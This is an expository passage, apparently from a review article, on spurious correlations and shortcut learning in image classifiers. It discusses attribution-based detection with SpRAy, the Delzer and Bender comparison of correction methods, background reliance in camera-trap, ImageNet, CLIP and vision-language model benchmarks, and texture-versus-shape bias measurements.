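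Qiao and colleagues report that the method's worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. That gain is small in a field where baselines differ by twelve points, and the method still needs group labels to set the weights. On Waterbirds, pretrained features may now matter at least as much as the choice of correction, because Rammohan and colleagues, using the largest DINOv2 model and no group labels in training, got a higher score than group DRO's.

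### When nobody has named the cue

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that identified horses by a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of the picture. No one had thought to give the pictures group labels for the tag, so none of the methods above would have helped. An attribution map can help. It is a heatmap like the one that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs, and on a picture of a horse with the tag, it highlights the tag.

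*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to calculate such a map. The method starts with the network's output and distributes that number backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron's share is 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total stays the same at each layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the network's output.

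A map explains only one answer. On a horse picture without the tag, the map may show nothing suspicious, and a developer who looks at a few such pictures could conclude that the classifier is fine. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, therefore compares the maps for a whole dataset. It calculates the similarity of two maps h_i and h_j as

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

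where σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then links each map to its most similar neighbours and looks for clusters in the resulting network of links. If the classifier sometimes relies on the tag and sometimes on the horse, the maps should form two clusters. A person inspects the clusters and decides which one represents a shortcut. The clusters can also provide the missing group labels, because they separate the pictures with the tag from those without it.

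Explanations of this kind work best for people who already suspect a cue. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that such explanations can miss cues nobody knows about in advance. One reason is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. It can pick out a copyright tag in the corner of a picture, but it can't distinguish a colour cast from a background texture when both cover the same pixels. SpRAy can partly avoid this problem by comparing maps from deeper layers of the network, but a person can't read those maps directly.

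### A test with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods with very little data. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and they prepared two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes, which left two minority groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue was unrelated to the label in one class but nearly constant in the other, so only one minority group was this small.

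The five tasks were:

- **Squares:** tell dark from bright squares, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
- **Smiling:** tell smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue.
- **Blond:** tell blond from other hair in CelebA, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with the hospital's colour cast as the cue.
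- **Follicles:** tell two stages of ovarian follicles apart by their cell layers, with the size of the follicle as the cue. The researchers left this dataset of 1,507 images as it was, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

They trained one small network (a ResNet-18) from scratch for each version and applied every method to that network. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network got 99.0% of the validation images right but only 55.3% of the images in a test set with groups of equal size.

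Two of the five methods were DFR and group DRO. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal features that represents the cue. In its simplest form, this direction is the average of the features of images with the cue minus the average for images without it, calculated within one class so that it doesn't also capture the label. P-ClArC then gives every image the same amount of the cue. It replaces the features a with

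a − v (v · (a − z))

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the images without the cue. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along v. Both methods need labels for the cue.

The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to reverse the network's answer, for instance from "not smiling" to "smiling". A teacher, ideally a human expert, then checks the new picture. If the mouth has changed, the network was using the right feature, and the method discards the picture. If only the watermark has changed, the teacher keeps the old label, and the method adds the picture to the training data as a new exception to the shortcut. CFKD is the only one of the five methods that can work when the minority groups are completely empty,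 as in the tank story.

The next table shows the results with correct group labels. Each cell gives the mean of the four group accuracies, then the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender selected the settings by mean group accuracy on the validation set.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
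| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
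| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
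| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four rows and RR-ClArC in three. Averaged over all nine rows, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% for CFKD, 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for group DRO and 35.8% for DFR. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy.

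Bender and other colleagues developed CFKD, and the study used their published code and settings for it, so an independent test would be more convincing. CFKD also had a source of information that the other methods lacked. Its teacher was a second network, used in place of a human expert, that the researchers had trained on data with equal groups. This network judged four generated images for each original, or about 4,000 per dataset. A human expert could label all 1,000 originals by group in a fraction of the time it would take to judge that many images.

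DFR and group DRO, however, were tested under unusual conditions. Delzer and Bender had no spare images for DFR, so they retrained the last layer on 32 images from the training set, which the network had usually memorised. DFR came second on Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network still got about 18% of them wrong. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that already fitted most of its data. The low scores show that both methods struggle when there are only eight exceptions, but they don't show that the methods would do poorly with hundreds.

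### Automatic group labels

Four of the five methods need group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect. On the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the minority group, but only six belonged there. The labels were too poor to use on asymmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17, and both Blond datasets.

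SpRAy often found a different pattern from the one the researchers were looking for. It grouped the Camelyon17 images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures, and the Blond images by background colour. These may be real shortcuts that arose by chance in the small samples, but a developer who used the clusters as group labels would correct for the bar or the background colour instead of the shortcut under study.

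Finding the groups also took manual work. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable ones, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional plot. They tried many layers and settings, and they already knew which cue they had planted. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same labels.

The next table compares mean group accuracy with correct labels and with SpRAy's labels.

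| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

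Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC on Follicles ended up below the uncorrected network. But some changes can't be due to label quality. On Squares, where SpRAy's labels were nearly the same as the correct ones, RR-ClArC gained seven points in one version and P-ClArC lost nine in the other. Differences of this size between methods in the main table may therefore also be due to chance, especially since each row starts from a single trained network.

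### Choosing settings with two validation images

Much of this noise comes from the validation set. If it contains two images from a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 50% has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

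When Delzer and Bender searched for the best layer at which to apply P-ClArC on the asymmetric Blond data, the first layer did best on the validation set, but the sixth did best on the test set. On Follicles, their search selected a version with a mean group accuracy of 76.6% instead of an almost identical one with 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels on the same dataset, picking an RR-ClArC model at random would have worked about as well as picking one by its validation score.

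CFKD avoids the problem by instead measuring the share of generated pictures in which the teacher agrees that the label has really changed. This measure needs no group labels, but its reliability is limited by the quality of the teacher and the image generator.

Developers who use the other methods need more exceptions for validation, though perhaps not many. Liu and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, a tenth of its size, of which about 13 would have been waterbirds on land. JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. When they halved that smaller set, the accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

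## Backgrounds in real photographs, from cows on beaches to vision-language models

In Waterbirds, researchers chose the background for every bird, so they know how often each kind of bird appears with each background. In ordinary photographs, usually nobody has counted these pairings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes the best-known example, a cow on a beach. It shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial service, gave to three photographs. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also by the sea, was labelled "mammal" but not "cow".

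A cow on a beach is a rare combination, but three pictures are too few to show how often such failures happen. The published lists also include only five labels, so "cow" might have ranked sixth.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

To measure the problem, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. The background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on 13,553 pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. All the cameras were in the same region and recorded largely the same species. The table shows the share of animals the network misclassified.

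| What the network received | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed more than half of the errors at both familiar and new cameras, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than twice as high. Scenery doesn't explain all of that gap, because the cameras also differed in type and lighting, and some mistakes involved a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose or one that looked like a house cat. An unseen camera is also a new source of images, so this experiment is weaker evidence about rare combinations than the cow example.

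It does show how a background can become useful. Each camera had its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the camera from its rocks and bushes can predict which animals are likely. That helps at the same camera but is useless or misleading at another. Training on more pictures from the same cameras raised accuracy at new cameras only slightly. Accuracy on cropped animals there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

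The ability to find animals carried over to new cameras better than the ability to identify them. A detector's score for drawing boxes around animals fell only from about 77 to 71 out of 100 at new cameras. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) offers a practical remedy that uses a general detector to find the animals, then identifies them with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region.

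The 2018 error rates come from a network that is now old, but researchers still use the pictures. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to test whether a classifier works on another continent. This test is harder than the original because the species change along with the landscape.

### Swapping the backgrounds in ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most image networks at the time. They grouped part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They used a program to trace each object's outline so that they could paste the object onto another picture's background. To get a background without its object, they covered the box around the object with copies of a strip taken from the rest of the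 picture.

Researchers pasted objects onto two kinds of background, one taken from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a randomly chosen class. In the first kind, a fish would get the background of another fish picture. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

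The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, the kind of network used on Waterbirds, after two kinds of training.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Guessing would score 11%. The background therefore carries a lot of information about the label, and networks trained on backgrounds alone got 40–50% right. (Some of this may come from the size of the removed object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on the background pictures.)

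Changing the class of the background lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 points and the second's by 6.0. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. In a separate experiment, training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects were vulnerable to a background chosen against the model. For each of these objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts. If each background fooled the network on only 1% of objects, independently of the others, 207 backgrounds would be enough to reach the same figure:

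1 − 0.99²⁰⁷ = 0.875

Some backgrounds were much more powerful than that. The most effective insect background made the network call up to 52% of other objects insects.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the network classified about 35% of pictures correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. They report that it needed the background for these pictures, but that claim is too strong. A random background usually points to the wrong class, so the network might fail this test on an object that it could recognise against plain grey.

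Among the ImageNet models compared, the more accurate ones extracted more information from backgrounds alone, but they tended to lose less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds reduced this loss further and raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on the original images. All these results are for models from 2020 or earlier.

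### Polar bears on grass

CLIP and similar models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, probably including some of cows on beaches. To test whether this is enough, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They discarded pictures in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then ran one CLIP model on the rest and, for each species, kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst, provided the two scores differed by more than five points.

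The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy dropped from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. These are all ordinary scenes, and no animal was pasted onto a different background.

Choosing backgrounds this way exaggerates the drop for the model used to choose them, so the other models' results are more informative. In the table, B, L and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides a picture into. The models come from 2024 or earlier.

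| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, used to choose the pictures | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp-1B, more strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
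| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Five times as much web data made almost no difference to the B/16 model. Larger models and better-filtered data did help.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The evidence is thin, because they used a CLIP model to select the pictures. When the models are about equally accurate on the easier backgrounds, the advantage is sometimes tiny (accuracy drops 15.4 points for ResNet-50 and 16.0 for CLIP L/14 trained on LAION-2B). *From What to How* (2025) concludes the opposite, that CLIP resists spurious cues better than linear classifiers do, but its test drew partly on known quirks of ImageNet. The ranking may depend mostly on which models were used to find the cues.

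### Is it really the background?

A vulture photographed in a tree has folded wings and may be seen from a different angle than one in flight, so the two photographs differ in more than background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore tried to sort CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal by cause. Their method hides one region of a picture at a time and measures how much the match between the picture and the predicted label weakens. If the match weakens most when regions outside the animal are hidden, they attribute the error to the background.

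By this measure, the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on the easier pictures and 7.3% on the harder ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports this finding. For some CLIP models, the gap between the two sets hardly changed when the pictures were classified using a method that isolates the object.

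These results show that scenery can't account for the whole drop, but the 7% is probably too low. When the model labels a spotted cat a jaguar or a cheetah, it may rely mainly on the cat but still get the answer wrong because of the grass behind it. The method would count that as an error about the animal, because the animal contributed most to the answer.

Agarwal and colleagues' second experiment suggests a larger effect. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image generator to put each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the generator damaged the objects, and comparing the results with those for the original photographs can't rule this out. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this problem by including a control in which they pasted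 objects onto backgrounds from the same class.

The drop also varied widely around the average. Three classes lost more than 50 points, and three others lost almost nothing. Different models tend to have trouble with the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models and found an average correlation of 0.69 between the per-class gaps of pairs of models. A developer who cares about one kind of object should therefore test that object, because an average over hundreds of others is of little use in predicting the result.

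### Fire hydrants that are not there

Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for cues that mislead them. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each of these things is visible. The researchers ask a model, in three wordings, whether the object is in the picture, and compare its answers for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pictures. They do this for pictures with and without the object.

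Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it falsely reported one seven times as often for street scenes as for random pictures.

The next table gives averages over the object classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each number is the percentage of "yes" answers, so higher is better in the first two columns and worse in the last two.

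| Model and year of release | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, 2024 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, 2024 | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 2026 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

The 2026 model still missed more than four times as many objects when the cue was absent as when it was present. It is a small model, with nine billion parameters, so this result is only weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the table does not rank the four models, because they chose the cue with the largest gap separately for each one.

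Picking the largest gap also inflates the estimate. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects whatever the surroundings. With 100 pictures at each end of a ranking, the measured gap has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If we tested 20 unrelated cues and kept the largest gap, it would be about eight points by chance alone. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effect is real, and the hydrant example is hard to dismiss. But the 10.5-point gap for Qwen3.5 on COCO doesn't show that a missing cue lowers recognition by that much.

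Changing the prompts barely helped. The researchers told the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, asked them to describe the picture first, and named the worst cue, but a gap remained in every case. The problem starts before the language model processes the image. Simple classifiers trained directly on features from a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, had an average gap similar to Qwen2-VL's.

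### 124 cues from GPT-4o's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead of from cues. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as caused by a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

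To check each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the case if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower with the cue. That left 124 cues. Each cue has its original picture and the ten generated pictures with the cue, which makes 1,364 questions in total.

The table shows some of the scores, all from 2025.

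| Model | 124 original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 37.1% as the best score, which is the highest by a closed model on the original pictures. Two open models reached 37.9%, and o4-mini got just over half of the generated pictures right.

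These figures don't measure how often models err in ordinary use. The researchers chose the original questions because GPT-4o got them wrong, so its expected score on them is close to zero, and its 15.3% presumably reflects answers that vary between runs. The 124 cases are 0.2% of the questions the researchers started with, but this isn't an error rate either, since the filters may have discarded many real shortcuts. Choosing questions that GPT-4o got wrong also picks up some with doubtful answer keys, which would lower every model's score, although the human review should have removed most of them.

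A cue with no effect can pass the check with generated pictures by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 50% with and without the cue, it has a 13% chance of scoring at least 30 points lower on the ten pictures with the cue than on those without it. With three such models, the chance that at least one does so is about 34%. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect. Still, models from several companies scored below chance on the originals, as one would expect if the cue leads them all to the same wrong answer.

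### A gain of 43 points, and what it cost

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on original pictures with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and attending to the whole scene.

However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for their usual performance. But the model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since that answer was wrong in every training picture. That rule would work on new cues and fail on ordinary questions, which matches the results. Adding ordinary questions to the training data gave 64.8% on the originals and 74.5% on ordinary questions, a better balance but still below the 81.2% the model scored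 on ordinary questions before this training.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a more selective approach. It separates pictures that show the object without its usual cue from pictures that show the cue without the object. Training preserves the model's answers on the first set and lowers the probability of a false "yes" on the second. The paper reports fewer hallucinated objects for models including Qwen3.5 9B, with overall performance maintained or improved in most of its tests. A model could not satisfy this training by always rejecting the obvious answer, because the first set contains objects whose presence it should confirm.

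### When the background is good evidence

People use context too. A brown blur in a pasture is probably a cow, and a person who refused to guess would be wrong more often than one who did. Xiao and colleagues make this point and call reliance on backgrounds "a nuanced question". A model that ignored the scene entirely would lose useful information.

But context should matter less as the view of the object gets clearer. By Bayes' theorem,

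odds of a cow = odds given the scene × strength of the evidence from the animal

where the last term is how many times more probable the visible shape is if it is a cow than if it isn't. Suppose one beach photograph in 10,000 contains a cow. If the shape is a blur that is 100 times more probable with a cow, the odds are still about 100 to 1 against, and "no cow" is the right answer. If the animal is in full view and the shape is a million times more probable with a cow, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour. A model that still answers "no cow" is giving the beach too much weight or getting too little from the animal.

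The defence therefore works for many camera-trap pictures, which can be dark, blurred or half empty, and for some of CLIP's confusions between similar species, where habitat is a sensible tiebreaker. It doesn't work for most of ImageNet-9, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures, and classes such as fish and vehicle are easy to tell apart. Yet the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes got 24.4% wrong on random backgrounds, compared with 10.1% on backgrounds of the right class. The defence also fails for the umbrella in the sunshine, where the evidence for the right answer is visible.

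Whether a developer should reduce a model's use of context also depends on what the model is for. Someone sorting holiday photographs may prefer the higher average accuracy that context provides. A biologist using camera traps to learn where animals live needs a model that relies less on context, because an animal outside its usual habitat is often the most valuable sighting and the one that a classifier relying on habitat is most likely to get wrong.

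## Texture against shape in object recognition

A developer can crop out a misleading background, but texture is part of the object itself. Fur is good evidence for a cat in any setting, so a network that relies mainly on texture can do well on ordinary photographs but might fail on a cat without fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on texture or shape by using images in which the two indicated different objects.

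### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and the textures for many man-made objects showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

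They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its surface statistics match another. They made five images for each pairing of the 16 shape categories with the 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a conflict.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

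shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 150 images, the texture in 450 and something else in 600, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%. Random guessing would give 50%, because a guess is equally likely to match either cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

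### Training on restyled pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the networks' bias toward texture. They rendered every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. Networks limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among their top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but only 10.0% of restyled ones.

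A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The next table shows the other changes. The last column is an error score for images damaged by noise, blur, weather or similar effects, so lower is better.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Object detection score | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
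| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The table supports the claim that adding restyled pictures to ordinary ones helps. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title, which says that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The network trained only on restyled pictures scored 16 points lower in accuracy and did no better on damaged images overall, although it did better with noise and worse with most kinds of blur.

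Geirhos and colleagues also argue that shape features learned from restyled pictures carry over well to ordinary ones. But they started from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet, so some of the networks' performance on ordinary pictures may come from that earlier training.

### Close to the human score

Later models score much higher on shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Its developers trained it on about four billion images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers by checking which label best accounts for a picture, and their scores fell within the range of individual people, 92% to 99%.

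| Model or observers | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% |
| CLIP L/14 | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, restyled pictures | 81% |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion parameters | 87% |
| Parti, image generator | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, image generator | 93% |
| Imagen, image generator | 99% |
| Adults, average | 96% |

Models can learn to favour shape without being large. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias of 90% for a ResNet-50 whose training imitated the development of human sight, compared with 34% for its control and 88% for children aged four to six. Ordinary training can still produce models that rely on texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision encoders trained on a small version of ImageNet mostly followed texture, while those trained with guidance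 from language shifted towards shape.

### Asking for the texture

A vision-language model can be told which cue to use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the conflict images with multiple-choice questions. With a neutral prompt, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. GPT-4V had a shape bias of 47.9% and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

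The researchers then asked the models for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image, and used a language model to search for prompts that worked better. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so the prompts may work less well on new ones. Requests for texture usually had more effect than requests for shape.

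People can't switch completely either. Told to ignore shape, they still had a shape bias of about 70% in the 2018 experiment.

The models seem to encode both shape and texture but give an answer based on only one. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the confidence scores of three models and found that almost all the confidence went to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

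### What the ratio hides

Shape bias does not measure how often a model is right. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model could score high by naming the shape in a few images and answering nonsense on the rest. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that names 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

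A network's shape bias can become more like a human's even as the network gets worse at recognizing objects. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNets' weights, accuracy fell and shape bias rose. One likely reason is that a network with a shape bias of 22% moves towards 50% as its answers become random.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels are allowed as answers. With all the ImageNet labels allowed, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, averaged over many CNNs. Allowing only the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with only the test's categories.

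The human score of 96% may be partly due to textures that people could not recognise. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures from the test, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the conflict-image test that shows shapes and textures separately, using objects that people and networks can recognise from one or the other. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. This suggests that the network can use both kinds of evidence about equally well. The new test doesn't show which kind the network would rely on when the two conflict, which is what the original test was meant to measure.

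### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to forcing a choice between texture and shape, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures. The paper also finds three faults in the 2018 design. The transferred textures contain colours and bits of outline. These textures cover the background as well as the object, so the network receives more texture than shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

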